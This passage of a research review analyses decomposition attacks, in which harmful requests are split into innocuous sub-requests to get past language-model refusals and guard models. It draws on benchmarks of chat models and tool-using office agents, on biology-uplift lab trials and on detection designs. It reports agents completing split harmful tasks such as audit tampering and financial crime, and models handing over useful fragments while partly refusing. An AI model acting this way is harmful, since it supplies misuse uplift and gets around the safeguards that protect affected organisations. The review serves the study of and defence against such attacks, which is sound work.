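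A loss is expected on questions the model answers willingly, because a weaker model writes the sub-requests, may leave out something important, and then has to make sense of the answers. The robot builder would also do better with the finished plan than with separate notes on torque and batteries. However, WMDP is the easier set, so working in steps had less room to help there and might help more on hard questions.

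Another of their checks avoids this problem by keeping to the BSD questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered its own sub-requests, without a strong model, and scored between 27.6 and 33.2 percent, depending on the number of sub-requests. The extra training for the splitting model made no real difference. The score was 50.6 percent when GPT-5 answered the sub-requests and 68.8 percent when o3 did. Breaking up the question may add a few points by itself, but most of the gain came from the strong model's knowledge.

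The stronger version of the attack extracted more of that knowledge, raising the score from 52.0 to 68.8 percent against o3 and from 52.8 to 65.6 percent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made no difference against o3-mini, which was already answering nearly everything.

So refusals still reduce what the attacker gets even when splitting works, because the answers come back in pieces and a weaker model has to put them together. Brown and colleagues measured this more directly by attacking a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 126 easier biology questions. It got 40 percent right when asked directly and 84 percent through decomposition. Also jailbreaking any sub-requests it refused raised the score to 87 percent. A copy of the model with its refusals trained away did better than every attack.

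### Fifty questions and a key written by models

With only 50 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone. Running an attack five times averages out luck within the runs but doesn't reduce this error, because the questions are the same each time. The 1.7-point gap on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is smaller than the effect of a single question. The 12-point gap on o3 is only a little more than one standard error of the difference if the two scores are treated as separate samples, though a question-by-question comparison might be more precise. The 32-point gap on GPT-5 is well beyond chance. The claim that splitting helps most against firm refusal therefore rests largely on the GPT-5 result and a reasonable explanation for why it would be true. The cybersecurity set has only 15 questions, so one answer moves the score by almost 7 points.

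The answer key is based only on agreement among several strong models, not on expert judgment. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, in which case a correct answer is marked wrong. A shared mistake would also inflate the attack's measured success, since the strong model under attack is likely to make the same mistake and be marked correct.

Brown and colleagues offer some evidence that the questions test real biology. Across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on BSD closely tracked general ability on difficult biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation for WMDP's biology questions was 0.11. Stronger models did better on BSD, so its answer key can't be random. But stronger models would also do better if the key simply recorded what strong models believe. The correlation doesn't rule this out, though a panel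 of biologists could by checking the answers.

The weak baseline is low by design. The last filtering step selected questions that two models got wrong, and the same two models later served as the attacker's models. This lowers r_weak to about the level of guessing and leaves as much room as possible for uplift. It is a sensible way to test whether uplift can happen at all, but it makes the result a poor estimate for refused requests in general, because the 50 questions are the hardest 4 percent of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. On the other 96 percent, the attacker's own model already had some success, so a strong model had less to add.

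### Attackers with better models

The baseline also depends on which model the attacker has. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. They used six sub-requests per question and little tuning, so the attacks could probably score higher. Scores are in percent, and the score for Kimi K2 alone is calculated from its reported uplift.

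| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Qwen2.5-72B answered 68 percent of the questions correctly without help, more than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5 answering its sub-requests. For these questions, an attacker with the 7B model and the hardware to run the 72B model would have gained more by downloading the larger model than by extracting answers from GPT-5 piece by piece.

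GPT-5 added 10 points (±5) to Qwen2.5 72B and nothing measurable to Qwen3 235B. Gemini 2.5 added 20 points to Qwen2.5 72B and 12 to Qwen3 235B. The uplift had shrunk but not disappeared, and it depended on both the strong model and the weak one.

Llama 3.1 405B appears to gain far more, 37 points with GPT-5 and 47 with Gemini 2.5. But Brown and colleagues note that Llama and Kimi K2 scored low alone partly because they refused questions. An attacker can train those refusals away, so the fair baseline would be the model's score after that training. Otherwise, refused questions are counted as ones the model couldn't answer, which makes r_weak too low and the uplift too high.

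An attacker with a better model of their own therefore succeeds more often and usually gets less uplift from the safety-trained model. Jones and colleagues saw mainly the rising success rate, and were right that capable weak models can make combinations more dangerous. But a provider that wants to know what its own model contributes needs the difference between the attacker's success rates with and without it. That difference changes whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model or the provider releases a stronger one. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep re-evaluating a model for as long as it is in use.

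The baseline also leaves out the internet, as it did for Glukhov and colleagues. Brown and colleagues say that a web search or an open-weight model is enough for most tasks in older benchmarks, but in their own experiments r_weak is the score of a model answering from memory. The real uplift would be zero for any of the 50 questions that a search engine could answer.

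## What happens when the target is an agent that uses tools

Unlike a search engine, an AI agent can read files, run commands, edit databases and send messages through whatever accounts its owner gives it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had already used one in a hacking campaign.

When the target is an agent that uses tools, the last step of a decomposition attack, combining the results, changes. A robot builder who asks a chat model about motors and batteries still has to turn the answers into a plan. But suppose an office forbids its agent to reserve all ten meeting rooms for one team. If someone sends ten separate requests and the agent books one room each time, the team ends up with all ten rooms. Nobody has to put any text together, because the bookings add up in the booking system.

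The attacker therefore no longer relies on a weak model to combine separate answers, a limitation that held back the attacks on biology questions. But every step now has to work, because a booking in the wrong building leaves the intended room free, whereas a slightly wrong figure for motor torque may still help the builder. A late refusal also protects less than it would in a chat, since the team keeps nine rooms even if the agent declines the tenth booking.

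### A simulated workplace

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vikhyath Kothamasu, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav present DecompBench, a benchmark they built to measure how agents respond to decomposition attacks. Its 253 tasks cover eight categories of harm, such as audit tampering and financial crime. They take place in a simulated workplace with ordinary office software, including a PostgreSQL database, GitLab for storing code and OwnCloud for sharing files. The average task involves 2.6 of these services, and in about one task in nine the agent also deals with simulated people.

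OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the tasks from abstract outlines of attacks, then split each into three to nine sub-requests, for a total of 1,522. For the splitting, the researchers gave it only the finished task and a description of the workplace, to match what a real attacker would have.

Seven agents attempted each task in two versions. The whole version gave the agent the complete task in a single prompt, and the split version gave it one sub-request at a time. In the split version, the researchers cleared the conversation history after each sub-request to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one, so only changes to the workplace carried over. They reset the workplace before each new task.

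They scored each task with about four checkpoints, which are yes-or-no conditions that a successful attack must meet. In the meeting-room example, one checkpoint might be that the calendar for room seven shows the team's name. A task counted as complete only if the agent passed every checkpoint. Fixed rules decided about three quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o judged the rest, at least in part. One researcher labelled 150 of those by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 91 percent.

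### Refusals and completed tasks

The table gives results in percent. An agent "refused" a split task if it explicitly declined any one of the pieces.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Checkpoints passed, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 87.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
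| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 64.5 |

Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3 and 96.4 percent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the split ones. They each completed at most 2.8 percent of the whole tasks and between 42.7 and 68.3 percent of the split ones. The seventh, a small open-weight programming model called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks. Splitting roughly doubled the share it completed, from 15.7 to 32.0 percent.

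Every agent refused less often in all eight categories of harm. Task completion showed no common trend with the number of sub-requests, though tasks with more sub-requests also differ in other ways.

The last column shows that many unfinished attacks still changed the workplace. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7 percent of the split tasks but passed 61.9 percent of the checkpoints. An agent that alters only half of a company's records still harms the company, so the completion rate alone may understate the damage.

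### What stopped the other attempts

Depending on the agent, 67.9 to 97.2 percent of incomplete attempts at split tasks failed because the agent made a mistake or couldn't carry out a step, rather than because it refused. The most common mistake for four of the seven agents was misusing a service, for example by sending the database a malformed command. No single cause accounted for more than 30 percent of any agent's errors. In one case, the agent misread a value partway through, used the wrong value in every later step and kept reporting success.

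GPT-5-mini made such errors in 198 attempts over three runs. In 57 percent of those attempts, the first error came in the final third of the sequence. A model more reliable at routine office work would probably complete some of these attacks.

However, "execution error" covers every attempt that the agent neither finished nor explicitly refused, so it could include cases where the agent skipped a suspicious step without saying so. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a similar category in their own tests of agents and traced 74 percent of the cases to technical errors, which leaves about a quarter with some other cause.

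The larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer split tasks than the small ones. Kothamasu and colleagues read the logs and attributed this to overthinking, but refusals also seem to have played a part, judging by the table. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and its refusal rate was 11 points higher. Claude Opus 5's completion rate was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's, and its refusal rate was 8 points higher. The newer models seem somewhat better at recognising harmful tasks that have been split up, but a good part of their apparent safety may come from poor task performance, which their developers have every reason to fix.

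### Splitting also makes the work easier

The whole version of a task describes only the final state of the workplace, while the split version tells the agent what to do at each step. Some of the increase in completed tasks could therefore come from better instructions rather than from the requests looking less harmful.

The results show signs of this. In an average run, GPT-5-mini didn't refuse about 30 of the whole tasks, yet it completed none of them, so getting past refusals can't by itself explain how it finished 68 percent of the split tasks. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 33 percent of the split ones. This comparison is rough because the tasks it refused may have been easier or harder than the others.

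GPT-4o supplied the extra planning. It is much more capable than the small models that split the questions in the earlier biology experiments, and an attacker with a worse plan would probably complete fewer tasks. A person who knew the workplace well might do better.

As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none of them but completed none, passing 5.9 percent of the checkpoints, so willingness alone was not enough. But the researchers didn't give this model the split tasks, so the control doesn't show how far it would get with the same step-by-step plan.

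An attacker may also have a better model than an 8-billion-parameter one from 2024. The open-weight GLM-5.3 completed 53.0 percent of the split tasks, about as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than Claude Opus 5. On these figures, anyone with the considerable hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 would have little reason to send the pieces to Anthropic or OpenAI. DecompBench therefore gives strong evidence that splitting gets around refusals, but weaker evidence about how much it helps attackers do what they otherwise couldn't.

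### How far to trust the benchmark

The three guard models judged each piece separately and labelled 96.5 to 97.3 percent of the pieces benign on average. A person who labelled 150 pieces agreed with the models at least 94 percent of the time.

A guard model that flags only three percent of the pieces can stop a larger share of attacks, because each attack has about six pieces and the model needs to catch only one. The three models flagged 41, 46 and 53 of the 1,522 pieces on average. If a guard model ended each attack at its first flag, it would stop at most 16 to 21 percent of the tasks, and fewer if some tasks contained several flagged pieces. To decide whether such a filter was worth having, a provider would also need to know how often it wrongly blocked ordinary office work.

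The four larger models had only one benchmark run each. Fully testing one model takes about 15 hours for the whole tasks and another 36 for the split ones, because the workplace software has to restart between tasks. The three smaller models had three runs each, and their completion rates on split tasks had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 3.8 points. If the larger models vary by similar amounts, this variation is too small to explain increases of 40 points or more, but it could explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3.

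Audit tampering makes up 24.5 percent of the tasks and financial crime 22.1 percent, while each of the other six categories makes up 5.9 to 13.0 percent. No category was consistently the easiest or hardest across agents, so a more even mix might not change the averages much. All the tasks are in English.

A bigger concern is that a synthetic workplace may not represent a real company well, since real staff may notice an odd entry and permissions may keep an agent out of the payroll system. The attacker in DecompBench also needs an agent that already has access to the company's services. Clearing the history hides earlier requests from the agent, but all the pieces of the task still reach the same database and file store. This setup fits a dishonest employee or an intruder with stolen credentials better than a stranger with several chatbot accounts.

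### Two other tests of agents

Li and colleagues' benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 harmful tasks, each spread over several turns of one conversation, with an average of 3.19 turns. The agent can see the earlier turns, so defending is easier than in DecompBench. The agents work with files, a web browser, a database, a note-taking service and a command line.

Spreading a task over several turns raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only about 30 percent of the tasks use decomposition. The rest keep the harmful instruction in one piece and disguise it, which is closer to a jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4 percent of the decomposed tasks and 73.2 percent of the disguised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Helpful to a Fault* used a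 separate automated test and also found that agents complete substantially more illicit tasks over several turns than from a single prompt.

The other benchmark, by Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, has 356 workplace tasks. It includes malicious users, who make their requests whole, and harmless users whose agent meets a manipulative colleague. Kothamasu and colleagues picked out the 99 tasks with a malicious user and ran them, together with all of MT-AgentRisk, on three of their own agents. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, in percent, show how much the choice of tasks matters:

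| Benchmark | Refused, whole | Completed, whole | Refused, split or spread over turns | Completed, split or spread over turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DecompBench | 90.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 68.1 |
| MT-AgentRisk | 54.5 | 31.8 | 19.5 | 44.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 29.3 | 30.3 | – | – |

Kothamasu and colleagues take the high refusal rate on DecompBench's unsplit tasks as a sign that those tasks are more harmful, and the lack of completed ones as a sign that they are harder. Both leave splitting more room to make a difference than on MT-AgentRisk, where the same agent completed almost a third of the tasks when it got them whole. The 68-point increase on DecompBench was measured on tasks that agents nearly always refuse when they see them whole.

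In their original experiments, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 49 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini, counting only tasks in which the agent reached a point where it could do harm. These rates come from GPT-4.1, which read the agents' logs and counted attempts as well as completed harm. Programs that inspected the workplace afterwards found actual damage in 49 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 32 percent for o3-mini. The researchers also noticed that agents sometimes took steps that were each safe but added up to an unsafe result, even though nobody had split those tasks on purpose.

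Li and colleagues also tested a defence called ToolShield. Before deployment, the agent experiments with a new tool in a sealed-off environment and writes notes on what can go wrong, which stay in its context while it works. The notes cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 72 to 22 percent, and the agent refused none of 170 ordinary tasks. If someone cleared the agent's history after every request, it would still have the notes but not the earlier requests it needs to detect the pattern.

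### When the system does the splitting

Some companies use an orchestrator, a model that breaks a job into pieces and hands them to other agents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues argue in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026) that such a system can split a harmful task without being asked to. For example, a user sends one routine-sounding request, and the orchestrator plans to fetch customer records, format them and publish them through an outside service. A filter passes each step, but the full plan sends personal data out of the company without the required approval. This isn't a decomposition attack in the usual sense, because the attacker sends only one request, but a filter that judges each step alone has the same weakness against it.

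Ahad and colleagues tested 14 office scenarios with a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI as the orchestrator. By their criteria, ten of its plans broke company policy, although the two filter classifiers passed all 42 subtasks. When Llama 3.1 8B did the planning, five plans broke policy. They conclude that better planners make the problem worse, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the smaller one produced no plan in five scenarios.

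They also claim to prove that a better filter for individual pieces could not close the gap. The proof follows from their definition, which counts a plan as an attack only if every piece passes the filters. In their own measurements, though, Llama 3.1 8B scored the pieces one at a time against company policy, and in 12 of the 14 scenarios at least one piece got 4 out of 5, the score that counted as a violation for a whole plan. A more careful filter might therefore catch many of these pieces, but it would also block some acceptable requests. The same model flagged five of 14 requests that complied with the policy.

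Ahad and colleagues propose having another model check the whole plan before any agent starts work. Combined with simple rules about where data may go, this check caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. But a plan counted as an attack only if that same checking model had classified it as unsafe, so the perfect detection rate is circular. Eight harmless plans are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 30 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they simulated the agents with prompts, and that they still need to add scenarios and test the idea on working systems.

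Splitting a request among several agents weakens some models' refusals but not others'. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* tests five models under 11 conditions. The researcher spread harmful questions over several files and, in some conditions, had sub-agents read them. DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful help fairly often in one of the multi-agent conditions. Gemma 4 31B gave it more often when a single agent read the files, but hardly ever when sub-agents read them. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted the attack in all 11 conditions.

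## What makes these attacks stronger or weaker

Models differ in how well they resist split requests. Even when a model doesn't refuse, the attack works only if the model knows the answers and the attacker can ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and combine the correct ones. Some tasks also require skilled manual work.

### The capability of the answering model

A better model gives fuller, more accurate answers to ordinary questions, including the ones an attacker asks. Liao and colleagues try to make this precise with a theorem that compares two risks. The deployed risk is the probability that recombining a real model's answers produces a forbidden result. The reference risk is the same probability for an ideal model that has perfectly learned how each question would be answered based on its training data. If the facts needed for a wheeled robot are scattered over a thousand web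 pages, the reference risk may be high even though no page contains the plan.

The gap between the two depends on excess loss, written Δ. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and excess loss is the part that the ideal model would avoid. If the attacker asks k questions, each with the same average excess loss, then:

|deployed risk − reference risk| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

For five questions and an excess loss of 0.004, kΔ / 2 is 0.01, and the bound is its square root, 0.1. If the reference risk is 30 percent, the deployed risk must lie between 20 and 40 percent. With an excess loss of 0.4, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

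The proof starts from the fact that excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal model's answers and the real model's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergences of k independent answers add up, and combining the answers can't increase the total. Pinsker's inequality turns that total into a limit on how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two models. The proof assumes that the model answers each question independently and that the attacker chooses all the questions in advance. As it stands, it doesn't cover a robot builder who waits to learn how much current the motors draw before asking about the battery.

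Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that risk must rise with scale. They assume that larger models have no more excess loss than smaller ones. Less excess loss narrows the range of possible risk around the reference risk from both sides, so a small model's risk could fall from 40 percent to 30 percent as the model grew. If the training data lacks the ingredients for the forbidden result, the reference risk is close to zero, and the risk of better models should approach zero too.

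The bound is also hard to use in practice. The loss covers a whole answer, so an answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) reaches 0.4 with an average excess of 0.004 per token. Refusals also add to the loss. If the ideal model never refuses, a real model that refused every question half the time would have an excess loss of at least 0.69, which already makes the bound useless for five questions. The theorem therefore applies better to a model that has had only its initial training than to the products people use.

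To test the idea behind the theorem, Liao and colleagues had a model break 100 instructions from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, into separate facts. They added the facts to a collection of web text, left out the instructions themselves, and trained small models of five widths on the result. The wider models assigned more probability to the missing instructions.

Wider models predict all text better, so the researchers added a control with another 100 instructions, which the main text and appendix describe differently. According to the main text, the training data also included supporting facts for the control instructions. If so, a difference might only mean that one set was easier to predict. According to the appendix, the control models learned facts about the other instructions and then had to predict the original ones. This second design is more informative because it shows how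 much having the relevant facts helps. The difference grew with model width. However, the researchers didn't test whether these models could answer questions, and the experiment relied on the model combining facts internally, whereas in a decomposition attack they are combined outside the model.

### The comparison over 600 harmful aims

The second experiment, which split each of 600 harmful aims into five questions, is closer to a real attack. The aims came in equal numbers from 12 fields ranging from chemistry to education. A 14-billion-parameter model that does not refuse requests split every aim and recombined the answers, so only the answering model varied. Four models judged the recombined results in pairs, choosing the one that gave more practical help towards the aim.

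Within two families of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, answers from larger models tended to produce more helpful results than answers from smaller ones. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because the models also differ in training data and safeguards.

No human checked the judgements, and the judges' agreement was sometimes low. At least three of the four judges picked the same winner for 73 to 97 percent of the aims, depending on the pair of models, compared with the 62.5 percent expected by chance. When Qwen3-32B faced OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at least three judges agreed on 80.8 percent of the aims, but all four agreed on only 20.5 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.066 for this pair. All four judges agreed far more often, on 75.2 percent of the aims, when Qwen3-32B faced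 the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The evidence that a large model helps an attacker more than a very small one is therefore fairly good, but the ranking of the strongest models is doubtful.

The judges also scored each result on its own, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98. It is odd that such a small model scored so close to the top. The judges may have given high scores to text that merely sounded convincing, or the 14-billion-parameter model may have supplied some of the content despite instructions to use only the answers. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no human calibration and no comparison with asking for the harmful result directly. Without a score for what the 14-billion-parameter model could write alone, the experiment can't measure misuse uplift.

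### Refusals of individual pieces

Llama-3.1-70B also judged whether each of the 24,000 answers was a refusal. An answer counted as a partial refusal if it contained a refusal or a warning but still gave useful information. The table gives percentages of each model's 3,000 answers.

| Answering model | Refused outright | Refused in part | Did not refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1 | 5.0 | 84.0 |
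| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4 | 8.7 | 85.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2 | 11.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 4.1 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 4.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.6 |

DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often, and it did comparatively poorly in the pairwise contest against the medium and large models of both families. Liao and colleagues attribute its poor results to the refusals, which left the recombining model with less material. That is plausible, because even a modest refusal rate can leave many tasks incomplete. If refusals fell at random, DeepSeek-Chat's rate of 11.1 percent per question would leave at least one gap in 44 percent of five-question tasks, compared with 9 percent at GPT-5.2's rate. Refusals probably cluster in the most suspicious tasks, so fewer tasks would have gaps.

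GPT-5.2 seldom refused outright but often refused in part. In the robot example, a model might decline to help with a wheeled robot but still give the builder the information they need, that the torque a cart requires depends on its weight, the slope and the size of its wheels. Liao and colleagues call this the critical failure mode, because a model can detect the danger and still provide fragments that are useful once recombined.

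The data shows that such fragments exist, but not how much they contributed. GPT-5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions without refusal, and those answers alone might explain its strong results. Recombining the answers without the partial refusals would show how much the fragments added. Withholding the fragments would cause more false blocks.

### Knowing what to ask and what to believe

Attackers who know less need more help from the model but find it harder to use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices did eight sets of biology tasks at a computer. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28 percent,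 while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

So the novices missed much of the information the models could have given them, either because they asked the wrong questions or because they didn't trust the right answers. A decomposition attack should make both problems worse. If a user describes the whole robot, the model may point out that the battery is too heavy for the frame. But if the user asks only about the torque for a two-kilogram cart, the model will give a correct figure for that cart even if the finished robot will weigh five kilograms.

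An attacker could leave the planning to another model, as in many of the experiments described above. But planning is still difficult for the best models, at least in laboratory research. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real biology projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but failed to identify which part of it mattered. The benchmark comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and has only 20 tasks, which each agent tried once. Still, it suggests that choosing the right question is a separate skill from answering it, and in a decomposition attack the attacker or the attacker's weaker model has to choose the questions.

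### How failures compound

If a task has six necessary pieces and the attacker gets each one with probability 0.9, the probability of getting all six is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Small changes in reliability make a large difference to the whole:

| Chance of getting each piece | Chance of getting all six |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

Cutting the failure rate per piece from 10 to 5 percent raises overall success by 21 percentage points, so a modest improvement in the answering model could make attacks much more successful. The effect of per-piece failures on overall success also helps explain why ordinary mistakes stopped so many agents in DecompBench, where tasks have about six pieces on average.

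The arithmetic assumes that every piece is necessary and that failures are independent. But the builder may be able to do without the distance sensor, and if failures cluster in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks will succeed.

Attackers can also try again, but only if they notice that an answer is bad. Suppose the robot builder can recognise every bad answer and replace it with a second attempt that is as likely to succeed as the first. The chance of getting each piece right rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of getting all six right rises from 53 to 94 percent. A builder who can't tell good answers from bad ones stays at 53 percent and doesn't know whether all six pieces are right.

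Recombination can fail even when every answer is correct. One answer may recommend a 12-volt motor and another a 6-volt battery, because neither question mentioned the other part. Whoever combines the answers has to notice the conflict and know which part to change. In their experiment, Liao and colleagues instructed the recombining model to preserve such conflicts and add nothing of its own, so a more skilled attacker could probably have done more with the same answers.

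### Work that no answer replaces

An attacker who gets instructions from a model may still have to do physical work to carry them out. Hacking and office fraud may not require any, but in biology and chemistry it can be the hardest part. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory studies had eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

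The participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent).

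The trial tested how much models help in general, not how well decomposition works. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and participants could describe the whole task to the model. A novice who had to split the task into disconnected questions would presumably have got less help from the same models. The models also date from mid-2025.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models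 made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range allows for a small disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but makes an increase as large as the fourfold one on computer-based tasks unlikely.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do the work by hand. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial was also easier than a real project in one respect, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

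In a commentary published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers warns that such a trial may underestimate what a model can do for people who learn to use it well. He also notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and he wants new trials about every six months.

### Wrong advice and newer models

Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told the Hindustan Times that one reason the novices failed, apart from any lack of manual skill, was that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) checked this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks.

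The DNA assembly task begins with a step that requires no laboratory work, in which participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a list and decide how to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had also requested wrong fragments, and their notebooks showed that they used them.

| Stage of the DNA task, among people with models | People remaining |
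| --- | --- |
| Assigned to use models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Losses compound from stage to stage, and the largest loss before the hands-on work came from choosing fragments. Of the 29 people who started the hands-on work with a sound plan, 41 percent succeeded. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose badly may also have been worse in the laboratory. Hands-on skill was also a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan failed.

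Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The mistakes that newer models avoid matter more to a decomposition attack than any other failure, because they occur in the answers themselves.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, a small trial by the developer Reflection of an early version of its Beam model. Novices wrote a plan for a hazardous biological task with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. This comparison comes close to measuring misuse uplift, but the result was not statistically significant, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and one participant earned about 85 percent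 of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

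## Detecting a split task within one conversation or account

A provider can't control how much an attacker knows or how skilled they are in a laboratory. It does receive every request the attacker sends to its model, though, and how well it can recognise a split task depends partly on how much its detector reads at once. Four designs are available when the requests come from one conversation or one account:

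| Design | What it reads | What the provider stores | What triggers action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model on one message | The latest request | Nothing | A high score for that request |
| Exchange classifier | A request and its answer, as the model writes it | Nothing beyond the exchange | A high score at any point in the answer |
| Conversation monitor | Everything in the conversation so far, sometimes including an unsent answer | The conversation | A judgement that the conversation as a whole has become harmful |
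| Account record | Selected requests from all of an account's conversations | Those requests and their scores | A judgement that the requests together show misuse |

### A guard model on one message

The simplest detector scores how harmful each request looks and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. This takes little compute and needs no history, but the detector evaluates only one piece of the task at a time.

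Brown and colleagues measured how much that matters. They had Qwen2.5-7B write sub-requests for the BSD questions, which safety-trained models refuse, and for WMDP questions, which those models answer. The detector had to tell which set each sub-request came from. They ran the same kind of test on jailbreak prompts.

They reported the results as AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of harmful prompts a detector catches against the share of harmless ones it flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

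| Detector | AUC on sub-requests | AUC on jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

As released, Llama Guard was only a little better than chance on sub-requests. Brown and colleagues then tuned it on a fifth of the prompts, all written by the same model that wrote the test prompts. A real provider would rarely know its attackers that well. Even with this advantage, the tuned detector would score a harmless sub-request above a harmful one about a quarter of the time.

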